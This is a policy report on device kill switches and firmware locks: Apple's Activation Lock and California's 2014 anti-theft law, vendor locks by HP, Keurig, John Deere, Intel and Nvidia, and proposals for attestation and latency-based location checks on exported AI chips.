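Apple had offered a service for locating lost iPhones, Find My, since 2009, and soon added a way to erase them remotely. Neither stopped a thief from erasing a phone and selling it as if it were new. Activation Lock tries to prevent this by linking the phone to its owner's account, as Apple's *Activation Lock security* and a support page from Apple explain:

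1. The owner turns on Find My, which also turns on Activation Lock. Apple stores the owner's account name on its activation servers and links it to the phone.
2. A thief erases the phone and sells it.
3. The buyer starts to set it up and connects it to Wi-Fi. The phone then sends Apple's server a request for an activation certificate, which it needs to finish setting up.
4. The server still has the link to the first owner, so the phone asks for that owner's account name and password.
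5. If the buyer cannot supply them, the phone gets no certificate and the set-up stops.

Neither erasing the phone nor changing its SIM card helps the thief, because the link is stored on Apple's server. The check also works in any country, unlike a network's block on the IMEI.

The lock is only as safe as the owner's password and passcode. Some thieves watch people in bars type their passcodes and then steal their phones, which gives the thieves full control of them. In 2024 Apple added Stolen Device Protection, which makes an iPhone harder to unlock or alter when it is away from familiar places such as home or work. This can also inconvenience the owner. Gary Davis, an Apple legal director, told MPs that his wife broke her phone's face-recognition camera when she dropped it, and had to go home before she could unlock the phone.

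Android phones have a similar lock called factory reset protection. It turns on by default when the owner adds a Google account, and anyone who resets the phone must then enter that account's details.

The owner normally turns on Activation Lock, and can also lock the screen remotely and display a message to whoever finds the phone. According to Apple, an organisation that owns its employees' phones can have its management system lock or unlock them through Apple's servers without involving the employees. Apple runs the servers, so no iPhone can complete its set-up without the company's approval. The entry for control is therefore "owner and a third party", even though Apple leaves the choice to the owner in ordinary use.

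### California makes a lock compulsory

Phone theft was a serious problem in American cities when Apple introduced the lock. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 962* (2014) cites a Consumer Reports estimate that 1.6 million Americans were victims of smartphone theft in 2012. More than half of all robberies in San Francisco that year involved a mobile device.

The bill's sponsors wanted every phone to have a lock because thieves cannot tell which phones are protected. If only some owners use the lock, a thief may still find it worthwhile to steal any phone and hope it is unprotected.

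The San Francisco district attorney's office campaigned for the bill. It said that by the summer of 2014 the makers of 97 per cent of smartphones sold in the United States had dropped their opposition, but CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, had not. According to the Consumer Federation of California, Max Szabo of the district attorney's office asked whether insurers were "hiding behind this lobbying group" to protect their profits. Insurers do earn money from customers who fear theft, but Szabo was arguing for the bill, and his question is not evidence that insurers had a role in CTIA's opposition.

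Minnesota had already passed a similar law in May. California's governor signed the bill on 25 August 2014, according to Plural's *SB 962* (2014). Its main terms were:

| Subject | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Phones covered | Smartphones made from 1 July 2015 and sold new in California, apart from some older models that makers cannot reasonably adapt |
| Effect of the lock | It must be able to stop an unauthorised user from making calls, texting, browsing and using apps, but need not block emergency calls |
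| Erasing | The lock must survive a factory reset |
| Set-up | The phone must prompt the owner to turn on the lock |
| Refusal | The owner can decline the lock or turn it off at any time |
| Reversal | An authorised user who gets the phone back must be able to restore it |
| Government use | Existing state limits on interrupting communications apply |
| Penalty | $500 to $2,500 for each phone a shop knowingly sells in breach of the law |

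The law does not require the lock to be on when the owner first starts the phone. The lock is opt-in, but owners have to respond to a prompt, which probably leads far more of them to turn it on than if they had to look for the setting.

### The fear of police misuse

EFF (2014) opposed the bill in a letter to a committee of the California Assembly. It agreed that anti-theft tools were useful but pointed out that Apple and dozens of other firms already offered them. A legal requirement could favour the phone makers' own tools over better ones from other firms.

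EFF was more worried that the police or criminals would use the switch. In 2011, the authorities had cut off wireless service during protests on BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system. California responded with section 7908 of its Public Utilities Code, which limited when officials could interrupt communications but also gave them a legal procedure for doing so. EFF argued that the bill would give them the technical means by putting a switch in every phone. When the bill passed, an article on the news site Common Dreams (2014) warned that the government could use it to suppress protests.

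The final law only partly meets this objection. The required lock must work against an unauthorised user when the phone is out of the owner's possession, so makers do not have to provide a way to disable a phone that a protester is holding. Owners can also refuse the lock. But the law does not specify who may trigger the lock, and it subjects government requests to section 7908 instead of banning them. EFF knew about this safeguard when it wrote, and noted that the section was due to expire at the end of the decade.

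EFF had a good point that legal limits are easier to remove than a function built into every phone. But the law probably added little to this risk for iPhone owners, because Apple had introduced its lock the year before.

### Did the lock reduce theft?

About 1.4 million mobile phones were stolen in the United States in 2023, according to Malwarebytes' *Stolen iPhones could soon be worth a lot less to thieves* (2026). That is about an eighth fewer than the 2012 estimate in the California bill. Many more Americans owned smartphones by 2023, so the risk to each owner probably fell further. But the two figures may measure different things, and neither shows why thefts changed.

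The lock's effect on theft would be hard to isolate. Makers sell much the same phones across the country, so states without a law got the lock too and cannot serve as a comparison. Comparing locked and unlocked phones in the same city does not work either. If the bill's sponsors were right that thieves cannot tell them apart, the lock would protect both equally, and researchers might wrongly conclude that it had no effect. Policing and second-hand phone prices also change over time, which complicates before-and-after comparisons.

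A widely used lock has not prevented large numbers of phone thefts in London. People reported about 64,000 smartphones stolen there in 2023 and 80,000 in 2024, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the record of a parliamentary hearing on phone theft. About 80 per cent were Apple devices. Davis told the same hearing that 91 per cent of Apple's British users had Activation Lock on. Thefts might have been higher without the lock, but it had clearly not removed the profit from stealing phones.

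London's Metropolitan Police gave Apple the details of 4,177 stolen iPhones to find out what had happened to them. Activation Lock was on in 70 per cent of them, and 84 per cent later connected to Apple's network, mostly abroad, according to the force's *Met Police urges phone manufacturers to fix security issues fuelling thefts*. Even if every phone without the lock connected, locked phones must make up at least 54 of the 84 percentage points, so at least 77 per cent of the locked phones connected (54 ÷ 70).

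A connection does not prove that someone could use the phone, so this may be a less serious failure of the lock than it looks. A locked iPhone has to contact Apple's server before it can ask for the owner's password, and it is unclear whether the published figures include attempts that failed at that step. The Met said it was still working with Apple to understand the data.

The price of stolen phones is further evidence that many remained useful. Darren Scates, the Met's chief digital officer, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that they sold on the street for £300 to £400. Some of that value came from parts. Apple extended Activation Lock to parts in 2024, but a digital forensics analyst told the committee that, as she understood it, a part from a locked iPhone would still work in another phone, though less well.

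### Should Apple and Google block stolen phones?

In October 2023 the Met asked Apple and Google to deny their online services to any phone reported stolen, identifying it by its IMEI. British networks already blocked such phones, but Scates said only about 10 per cent of the world's network operators took part in the shared blocking system. Apple and Google provide services to phones worldwide, so their block would also work abroad.

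By the hearing in June 2025, neither company had agreed. Davis said that Apple was considering the idea but feared that people would falsely report someone else's phone as stolen. More than 1,000 people a month already tried to impersonate Apple customers to get their data or delete their accounts. Simon Wingrove, a Google engineer, said that Google could already block a stolen phone through its owner's account, and that the industry would have to agree on any system based on the IMEI.

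The Met replied that Vodafone had seen no significant abuse of network blocking, and that a company could easily reverse a mistake. This is a reasonable answer for most owners, but the block would still cause trouble for someone whose abusive partner had reported their phone. The companies' worry resembles EFF's 2014 concern that people other than the owner would find ways to use the switch.

Kit Malthouse, a Conservative MP and former policing minister, suggested that Apple had a commercial reason to delay, because victims in London spent about £50 million a year replacing stolen phones. Davis rejected this. A reputation for theft could also put buyers off, and Wingrove said that Google's market research showed phone theft was one of users' main security concerns. Neither side showed that theft had much effect on which phones people bought.

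The hearing also covered a lock that owners do not control. Trustonic, a British firm, locks phones for mobile operators, shops and lenders in 35 countries. Its customers register each phone's IMEI before selling the phone, and Trustonic can then lock it within 30 seconds if it disappears from a lorry. Lenders use the same system to protect themselves when a customer takes home a $1,000 phone after paying only $100. Dion Price, the firm's chief executive, proposed a similar register for every phone imported into Britain, which his firm would be well placed to run. Owners would be free to opt out. He argued that people should not have to turn on anti-theft protection, just as they do not have to turn on the immobiliser in a car.

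These ways of disabling a phone differ mainly in who can trigger them:

| | Who triggers it | Where it works | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Lock | Owner turns it on; Apple's server enforces it | Anywhere, when someone sets up the phone | In use since 2013 |
| Network block | Network operator, usually after the owner's report | Networks that use the shared list | In use |
| Block by Apple or Google, using the IMEI | The company, after a report of theft | Anywhere the phone uses the company's services | Proposed in 2023; no agreement announced by October 2026 |
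| Lender's or shop's lock | The lender or shop, through a firm such as Trustonic | Anywhere the phone has a signal | In use in 35 countries, as of 2025 |

After the hearing, the committee urged the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, to take a tougher line with the companies, the Independent reported. MPs doubted the companies' claim that thieves mainly sold phones for parts, because the Met estimated that 78 per cent of stolen devices later connected to networks abroad. In March 2026 the policing minister, Sarah Jones, agreed that blocking online services could help but left the Met to lead the discussions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Mobile Phones* (2026). The same month the Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, told the companies to make stolen phones unusable or face a request for legislation, according to LBC's *Force tech giants to make stolen phones 'unusable bricks'*.

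In June, Apple and the Metropolitan Police (the Met) announced that they would share the identifiers of stolen phones and track whether the phones reappeared. Apple had also strengthened Stolen Device Protection to make it harder for thieves to change a phone's security settings, erase it or set it up as new. The Met's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks* presented this as making stolen phones unusable. However, the agreement covered sharing information rather than the IMEI block the Met had first requested, and the Met still wanted the government to prepare a law.

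Rowley claimed that the proportion of stolen phones reactivated had fallen from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent or less, according to LBC's *'You need to give up'*. The Met was more cautious in its written announcement, saying only that "a significant number" of phones in a recent sample had not been successfully reactivated. Rowley's comparison is doubtful if the earlier figure counted every phone that connected to a network. Recently stolen phones have also had less time to reach a buyer, so some may still be reactivated.

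Thefts have fallen, but the fall began before Apple's change. The Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026) gives these figures for phone thefts and robberies in London:

| Period | Offences | Change from the same period a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 81,439 | – |
| 2025 | 71,867 | Down 12% |
| January–August 2025 | 49,136 | – |
| January–August 2026 | 39,793 | Down 19% |

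The Met had earlier reported a fall of 20.6 per cent for January to May 2026. If it counted offences in the same way both times, the fall for June to August alone was about 16 per cent. Thefts therefore did not fall faster after the June announcement, although thieves may take time to notice that phones have become harder to sell. The police were also making hundreds of arrests and sending drones and fast electric bikes to the worst areas. The "four-year low" in the headline refers to August, when offences were the lowest for that month since 2022 but a fifth higher than in August 2022.

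Criminals are also targeting owners' passwords more often. The Met reports that they pose as trusted organisations or threaten victims to get the details needed to unlock a stolen phone. A stronger lock may therefore protect the phone but give thieves more reason to target its owner.

### Why owners accept the lock

As of October 2026, Activation Lock counts as "kept and used", since its main critics in London want a stronger lock rather than none. The 91 per cent uptake is better evidence of acceptance than the lack of protest over IMEIs or printer dots, because iPhone owners can turn the lock off. It does not prove that they all want the lock, because it comes with Find My, which many people use just to find a mislaid phone.

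Owner control, choice and stated purpose could each explain why smartphone kill switches were accepted. Because all three favoured acceptance, this case does not show which of them mattered. The availability of other phones matters less here, since a buyer who dislikes the lock does not need a different phone. Nvidia has since argued that phones are a poor model for kill switches in AI chips because phone owners control these features.

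Some evidence suggests that people would accept a stronger block that others could trigger. The Metropolitan Police reported that 83 per cent of 1,109 British adults polled online in May 2026 supported permanently blocking stolen smartphones. But a block on thieves is easy to support, and respondents may not have considered false reports or mistakes.

### Phones that stay locked

Activation Lock can also shut out people who have done nothing wrong. If an owner sells or gives away an iPhone without removing it from their account, the next person cannot set it up. *What Is iCloud Activation Lock and How to Check It*, published by ecoATM, a company that buys used phones, calls such a device an "expensive paperweight". Erasing the phone does not remove the lock for an honest buyer any more than it does for a thief.

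Apple advises buyers to check that a used phone is unlocked before accepting it. If they discover the lock later, they have to ask the seller to remove the phone from the account, which the seller can do remotely. This is difficult if the seller has disappeared, and a recycler who receives a box of old phones may not know who owned them. Owners can also lose the use of their phones if they forget their account details and cannot recover them.

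An employer can unlock its phones itself before selling them if it registered them with Apple's management service before anyone turned on the lock. Second-hand buyers have no such option under California's law, which allows only an authorised user, or someone that user has chosen, to turn off the lock. A way for strangers to remove it would help recyclers, but thieves would try to use it too.

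## Vendor firmware locks on printers, coffee makers, tractors and processors

Many locks restrict a device's owner, unlike Activation Lock, which stops strangers from using a phone. HP's printers refuse some cartridges made by other firms, and HP still uses this lock ten years after first apologising for it. Keurig partly withdrew a similar lock on its coffee makers within a year, and Nvidia removed a limit on its graphics cards after 20 months. John Deere has kept its full repair software from farmers.

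These locks all work in much the same way. The maker sets a rule, usually in firmware or in other software that runs the device. The device checks a part, a code or a task against the rule, and refuses or slows down if the check fails:

| Product | What the device checks | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| HP printers | A chip on the ink or toner cartridge | The printer will not print |
| Keurig 2.0 coffee maker | A marking on the coffee pod | The machine will not brew |
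| John Deere tractors and combines | Whether repair software has "paired" a new electronic part with the machine | The part may not work |
| Intel Pentium G6951 processor | An activation code | Some features stay off |
| Nvidia RTX 3060 graphics card | Whether a program is mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum | Mining runs at about half speed |

### Choice before and after purchase

Avoiding a lock usually costs a buyer much less before the purchase than afterwards. Suppose a printer costs £100 and only accepts cartridges that cost £20 more than another firm's. A shopper who knows this can choose a different printer at a similar price. An owner who finds out later has to spend another £100 to switch, which saves money only if they go on to buy more than five cartridges. Many owners will therefore keep the printer even though they resent the lock.

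Whether buyers know about a lock before they pay and whether they can escape it afterwards need separate entries. They might escape it by turning the lock off, refusing an update that adds it, or replacing the product at a bearable cost. The maker can also undermine the buyer's original choice by changing the rules after the sale, because the buyer agreed to a product with different rules.

### HP's cartridge lock

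On 13 September 2016, a lock in firmware that HP had sent out in March took effect, and many HP OfficeJet printers stopped accepting other firms' cartridges. More than 1,000 customers complained to 123inkt, a Dutch ink seller, according to IT Pro's *HP says it's sorry for banning fake cartridges* (2016). Neowin reported that the printers labelled working cartridges "damaged".

The delay was particularly unfair to people who bought a printer between March and September. They could have tried a cheap cartridge, found that it worked and bought several more. The writer Cory Doctorow, who campaigned with EFF against the lock, pointed out that customers might be left with a stock of useless ink or have recommended the printer to friends.

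HP's chief operating officer, Jon Flaxman, apologised on 28 September in HP's *Dedicated to the best printing experience* (2016) for poor communication about the lock, but not for the lock itself. He said it had affected only a small number of customers and promised an optional firmware update to remove it, which HP released by 12 October. He also said HP would keep using such features. Fortune (2016) described HP's response as a partial retreat.

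HP said the lock protected print quality, security and its intellectual property. The quality argument is weak because the printer checks the chip, not the ink. HP says refilled cartridges still work if they keep their original HP chip, so a printer can accept another firm's ink in an old HP cartridge and reject the same ink in a cartridge with a different chip.

The security argument is harder to dismiss, since the chip exchanges data with the printer. But RTM World's *HP Escapes Monetary Penalties in Class-Action Settlement* reports that experts have played down the risk of anyone hacking a printer through its cartridge. HP also has a commercial motive. Its chief executive, Enrique Lores, said at Davos in 2024, "We lose money on the hardware, we make money on the supplies."

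A year after the optional update of 2016, HP sent OfficeJet owners new firmware that again blocked other firms' ink, BetaNews reported.

Regulators and consumer groups mainly objected that HP had not told buyers about the lock. In Australia, HP promised the consumer regulator, the ACCC, that it would compensate customers who had been unable to use other cartridges. It had sold about 220,000 printers of the affected models there, and many came with the lock or received it in an update. Italy's competition authority fined HP €10 million. Euroconsumers (2022), a group of consumer organisations from Belgium, Italy, Spain and Portugal, settled a similar complaint. A company can answer this objection by warning buyers, without removing the lock.

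American lawsuits led to some limits on the lock. The Saveri Law Firm, which represented customers in a case about the 2016 update, says the settlement barred HP from reactivating the lock on their printers. A court gave the settlement preliminary approval in November 2018. HP settled a second case, about an update it sent out in 2020, without admitting wrongdoing, and a judge approved the terms in March 2025. The three named plaintiffs received $5,000 each and HP agreed to pay $725,000 in legal fees and expenses, but other customers received no money.

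The second settlement lets owners decline updates that include the lock, but only on 21 models, all of them LaserJets according to TechSpot. It also requires HP to tell customers what data it collects about their cartridges, Bloomberg Law reported.

HP now describes the lock on its website, where by 2024 it warned that an update could block other firms' cartridges, "including cartridges that work today". Most HP printers let the owner choose whether updates install automatically or only with the owner's approval. Customers who join Instant Ink, HP's ink subscription, have to accept automatic updates. Other owners who refuse updates miss security fixes, because HP delivers them in the same updates.

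In January 2026 HP extended the lock to at least eleven more models, some of which had gone on sale years earlier, according to ZEUS News' *HP, gli aggiornamenti del firmware bloccano anche le cartucce originali* (2026). People who already owned those printers could not have taken the lock into account when they bought them.

Some owners have had trouble even with HP's own cartridges. *Stampanti HP nel mirino* (2026), a summary of an investigation by the Italian consumer magazine Il Salvagente, reports that a March 2025 update made several laser printers reject original cartridges that had worked before. One owner's printer refused a new HP cartridge, apparently because HP's servers listed it as expired, and HP's support staff could only suggest buying another. The article blames the anti-copying lock, but checking an expiry date is different from checking for a genuine chip, so the cause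 is unclear.

As of 2026, HP has kept its lock, though it remains contested. Shoppers can avoid it by buying a printer with refillable ink tanks, though these printers usually cost more upfront.

### Keurig's coffee pods

Keurig's machines brew one cup at a time from a sealed pod. The Keurig 2.0, launched in August 2014, scanned each pod and would not brew any from a firm without a Keurig licence. It also did not work with My K-Cup, Keurig's own refillable pod, which owners of earlier machines could fill with any ground coffee.

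Keurig promoted the scanner as a way for the machine to recognise each drink and adjust the brewing. But Quartz's *Consumers really, really hated Keurig’s attempt to monopolize coffee pods* argued that Keurig was really a pod company rather than a maker of coffee machines, and was protecting its dominance in pods.

Sales of the machines soon fell. Vending Times gave the company's results for the quarter to 28 March 2015, and Zillman (2015) gave those for the next quarter:

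| Change from a year earlier | January–March 2015 | April–June 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of machines and accessories | Down 23% | Down 26% |
| Sales of pods | Up 7% | Down 1% |
| Total revenue | Up 2%, to $1.13 billion | Down 5%, to $969 million |
| Profit | Down 4%, to $155.5 million | Down 27%, to $113.6 million |

On 6 May 2015, Keurig's chief executive, Brian Kelley, told analysts that the company had been wrong to take the refillable pod away and would bring it back (Fortune, 2015). The company also said it would license more brands, but it kept the scanner, so sealed pods from unlicensed firms still would not work. Kelley played down the complaints as coming from a "small percentage" of users, according to Techdirt's *Keurig CEO Sort Of (But Not Really) Apologizes For Company's Ridiculous Foray*.

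The sales figures fit the idea that buyers rejected the lock. In early 2015, pod sales rose while machine sales fell. Most pods go to people who already have a machine, so we would expect this pattern if existing customers kept their old machines and avoided the new one.

But the lock was probably not the only cause. BuzzFeed's *The K-Cup In Crisis* asked whether Americans were losing interest in single-cup coffee, and Keurig was planning a cheaper machine. Machine sales fell further after Kelley's announcement, but the refillable pod was not due back in shops until the end of the year, so the drop does not prove that the retreat failed.

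On this report's scale, Keurig's lock was "kept but altered" in 2015. Customers did not need to organise a boycott, because anyone who disliked the new machine could choose not to buy it.

### John Deere's repair software

Mechanics need software for some repairs to modern farm machines, such as clearing a fault code, pairing a new electronic part with the machine, or restarting an engine after an emissions fault. Only Deere's own software can perform every electronic repair on its equipment. In January 2025 the FTC and several states sued Deere, alleging that it gave the full version only to authorised dealers and so held an illegal monopoly over repairs.

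Deere does not forbid farmers from repairing their own machines (Farm Policy News, 2025), but that freedom is of little use without the software. Replacing a tractor would cost far more than replacing a printer, and a farmer whose combine breaks down at harvest has no time to look for another make. Deere has argued that open access to its software could weaken safety and emissions controls. It also told the court that it could not monopolise repair services because it did not directly provide them, according to *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* (Raza, 2026).

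On 8 July 2026 Deere agreed to a settlement that would give farmers and independent mechanics the same repair tools as its dealers for ten years. Once more than half of its American dealers had a new tool, Deere would have to offer it to everyone else. The settlement would also bar dealers from retaliating against customers who used the tools. The order takes effect only when a judge approves it, and the FTC still listed the case as pending at the end of July.

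Farmers had also sued Deere, and in April 2026 the company agreed to pay them $99 million. More than 200,000 people may qualify, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026). If 200,000 claimed, payments would average less than $500 before legal fees. The money covers excessive labour charges by dealers, but not lost crops. The judge has given preliminary approval and will hold a final hearing on 19 January 2027. Deere (2026) said the agreement involved no finding of wrongdoing.

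Deere's restriction counts as "kept though contested" until these settlements take effect. In October 2026 the FTC and the Department of Agriculture opened a wider inquiry into the sale and repair of farm equipment, so other makers may face the same demands.

### Intel's paid unlock

In September 2010, Intel began selling a $50 code that turned on features it had built into its Pentium G6951 processor but switched off. The owner typed the code into a Windows program, which enabled an extra megabyte of cache, the fast memory inside the chip, and hyper-threading, which lets each processor core work on two tasks at once.

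The technology press criticised Intel's scheme immediately, although owners received the basic processor they had paid for and could ignore the offer of an upgrade. Chip makers routinely disable parts of a chip, because of a defect or to create a cheaper model, and few buyers object. But Intel's unlock code made it obvious that the extra circuits worked and that Intel was charging owners to use hardware they already had.

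The upgrade was also poor value. One reviewer found that Intel's Core i3-530, which had the same features and ran slightly faster, cost only $15 more than the Pentium. Buying it from the start would have been $35 cheaper than buying the Pentium and then the code. The code made most sense for people who already owned the Pentium and did not want to open their computer to replace it, and Intel defended the scheme on those grounds.

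Intel offered upgrades for four more processors in 2011 but ended the scheme later that year, so the feature counts as withdrawn. Bad publicity and weak demand may both have contributed. Given the price comparison, few people probably bought the code.

### Nvidia's limit on mining

Nvidia's lock checked what the owner was using the product for. Graphics cards produce the images in computer games, but they are also good at the repetitive calculations used to mine cryptocurrency. At the time, the Ethereum network paid miners in its currency, ether, for solving puzzles by trial and error. A card's hash rate is the number of guesses it makes each second, so halving the hash rate roughly halves the income a miner can expect from it.

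In early 2021 cryptocurrency miners were buying large numbers of graphics cards, and gamers struggled to find any. On 18 February, a week before Nvidia's RTX 3060 went on sale, Wuebbling (2021) announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the card's driver, the software a computer uses to control it, would detect Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed, or hash rate, by about 50 per cent. The driver did this on the owner's computer and did not need to report anything to Nvidia, unlike the company's later tracking software for AI chips.

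Nvidia said it limited Ethereum mining on the RTX 3060 so that more cards would reach gamers. It chose Ethereum because ether was thought to be the most profitable currency to mine with a graphics card, according to IT Pro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining*. The company also announced separate mining cards that could not be connected to a screen.

Gamers had good reason to welcome the limit, which did not slow their games and might make the cards easier to buy. TechPowerUp (2021) introduced the news with "finally!" Miners, however, would pay the same price for a card that earned them less.

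Some gamers and other users were sceptical. Broekhuijsen, in *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7*, reported that miners could still make up to $7 a day from the card. At that rate, a card bought at the official $329 price would pay for itself in 47 days, ignoring electricity costs. He added that Nvidia could not meet demand even before the latest rise in mining profits. Some readers called the limit a publicity stunt, and one who used graphics cards for 3D art feared that the driver would mistake other work for mining.

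The limit also suited Nvidia commercially. When mining becomes unprofitable, miners sell their used gaming cards, which compete with new ones. Miners cannot sell gamers a card that does not connect to a screen. The stated purpose may still be true, because a company can want both to supply gamers and to protect its future sales.

Trade journalists doubted that the limit would last. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* warned that similar restrictions in driver software had a poor record. In March 2021 Nvidia mistakenly released a test driver without the limit, and owners downloaded it before the company could withdraw it. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reported that Nvidia reinstated the limit in May. Nvidia also began selling limited versions of other cards, with a label on the box, but did not slow down cards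 that people already owned.

Ethereum stopped rewarding mining in September 2022, and Nvidia removed the mining limit from its graphics cards in a driver update the following month. The feature therefore counts as "withdrawn", but it had already lost its purpose, so the case is weak evidence of whether opposition can force a company to remove a lock.

### What buyers knew and whether they could leave

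| Lock | Did buyers know before paying? | Could they leave after paying? | Did people believe the stated purpose? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP | Not in 2016; HP's website now warns them | Yes in 2016, with the optional update; now only on some models or by refusing updates | Critics doubted the security and quality arguments | Kept though contested, 2026 |
| Keurig | The press covered it before launch, but some buyers probably missed this | They could buy licensed pods or replace the machine | Critics thought it protected pod sales | Kept but altered, 2015 |
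| Deere | Some did, but future repairs are hard to predict | Only at great expense | The FTC alleged an illegal monopoly | Kept though contested, 2026 |
| Intel | The processor did what its specifications promised | They could ignore the upgrade | Critics objected to paying for hardware they already had | Withdrawn, 2011 |
| Nvidia | Yes, from a week before the first sale | They could sell the card; games were unaffected | Many gamers did; others suspected a publicity stunt | Withdrawn, 2022 |

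HP and Keurig both sold a machine, relied on refills for much of their income, and used a lock to exclude rival suppliers. Keurig had to persuade people to buy a new machine with the lock, and many could keep an older one that accepted any pod. HP changed printers that people had already bought, so angry owners could not affect its printer sales until they needed a replacement.

HP says that checking cartridges is standard in the printing business, so printer buyers may also have had fewer alternatives than coffee drinkers. A cheap coffee maker is easier to replace than an office printer, and people can make coffee without any machine. The comparison supports the idea that choice before purchase puts more pressure on manufacturers, but it cannot separate that effect from the effect of having more alternatives.

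HP's warning gives new buyers more information than they had in 2016, but it does not fully restore their choice. Shoppers can compare ink prices today and see that HP may block other cartridges later, but HP can change the rule after the sale, so they cannot know which cartridges their printer will accept in three years.

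## How AI chips can prove identity and location, and how they could be disabled

AI chips, the processors that data centres use to train and run AI models, already contain identifiers. Researchers have also proposed adding locks like those in printers and tractors, mainly to enforce export controls. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced chips to China, but smugglers buy them through companies in other countries and ship them on. A smuggled chip that could prove its location would be harder to hide, and there would be less reason to smuggle one that needed regular permission to run.

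### From a number to a proof of identity

The factory writes a number into each chip while the chip is still part of a silicon wafer, a disc that holds many chips. A machine does this by blowing tiny fuses in a pattern that typically records the production batch, the wafer and the chip's position on it. An inspector can read the number through test pins on the circuit board. Nobody can restore a blown fuse, so corrupting the number is much easier than changing it to a chosen one, as the blogger nacicankaya explains in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*.

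TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's AI chips, probably keeps a list of these numbers. nacicankaya wants TSMC to publish a short code calculated from the whole list. The list could stay secret, but if anyone later altered an entry, the list would no longer match the published code, so a corrupt employee could not remove smuggled chips from it undetected.

A number inside the chip is also harder to fake than one on a sticker. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly used dummy servers with serial-number stickers to stand in for machines already sent to China, according to Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

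However, a computer can report a false number over a network, which was Schneier's objection to the Pentium III serial number. Recent data-centre chips overcome this problem with a digital signature, which relies on two mathematically linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The chip keeps the private key secret and uses it to calculate a signature for a message. Anyone who has the public key can check that the signature matches the message, but cannot use that key to sign anything.

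An attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity or state. A server can obtain one as follows:

1. The server sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip adds a short code calculated from its firmware and signs both with its private key.
3. The server checks the signature with the chip's public key.
4. The server checks a certificate in which the maker confirms, with its own signature, that this public key belongs to a genuine chip.
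5. The server compares the firmware code with the one it expects, to see whether anyone has changed the firmware.

The random number stops a computer from replaying an old answer. *Switch System Attestation View* describes this kind of arrangement for the equipment that links chips in one of Nvidia's large systems. Only the signing component can access its private key, and Nvidia supplies the certificate. Escrow agents, by contrast, kept a copy of every Clipper chip's key.

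Attestation is already in commercial use. Intel offers a service that checks attestations from Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips (Intel, 2026). According to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Google uses similar technology to make sure that nobody has compromised the chips in its own data centres. Chip owners therefore have their own reasons to want attestation, regardless of how governments use it.

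### Locating a chip by signal delay

A server can combine attestation with a stopwatch to limit where a chip could be. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to go there and back:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore receives a signed reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds. The chip must be within 1,000 km, so it cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. If the reply took 25 milliseconds, the limit would be 2,500 km, a range that includes part of southern China.

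A reply's delay sets only a maximum distance to the chip, so the slower reply would not show that the chip was in China, or even that it was far away. Cables rarely run in straight lines, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. A chip in the next building could therefore take 25 milliseconds to answer.

So an owner also gains little by delaying the replies. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that added delay enlarges the area where the chip could be, which would itself look suspicious. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that regulators could assume the worst about any chip they cannot locate. But honest owners with poor connections would then come under suspicion too.

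Fast replies are a bigger problem. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would assume that a chip with a 10-millisecond round trip could be up to 1,500 km away. Some systems instead estimate a likely location from typical internet speeds. These estimates are more precise but easier to distort, because an unusually fast connection makes a chip seem closer than it is.

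Several servers can narrow the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. If two servers 1,500 km apart each receive a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip must be where the circles of 1,000 km radius around them overlap, an area 500 km wide and about 1,300 km long. A third server may shrink it further.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses such overlapping circles to test a cloud company's claims about where its chips are. In one measurement, 169 remote probes responded. One reported a round trip of under a millisecond, but its registered location was too far away for that. The paper attributes this to an error in the register and discards the result. The method therefore also depends on knowing where the probes are.

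### How accurate is it?

The Chip Security Act is a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, cites a median accuracy of about 60 miles for these checks, and the Center for AI Safety, another supporter, says about 50. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) more cautiously predicts that the checks would typically identify only the country.

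FAI claims that a median error of 60 miles is good enough for "near perfect country-level accuracy". That does not follow, because half of the estimates would be more than 60 miles out. The claim may be true of a chip in the middle of a large country, but not of one in northern Vietnam, close to the Chinese border.

Researchers have tried a basic version of the check on Nvidia's H100 chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the demonstration used ordinary Google cloud servers. Neither Transformer nor Avellar and Grunewald give a figure for its accuracy. The demonstration is good evidence that existing chips can respond to such a check, but not that the check can place them within 50 or 60 miles.

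The cost would be small for a company of Nvidia's size. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, James Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel and now works on chip security, said he did not think the update would be much work for Nvidia.

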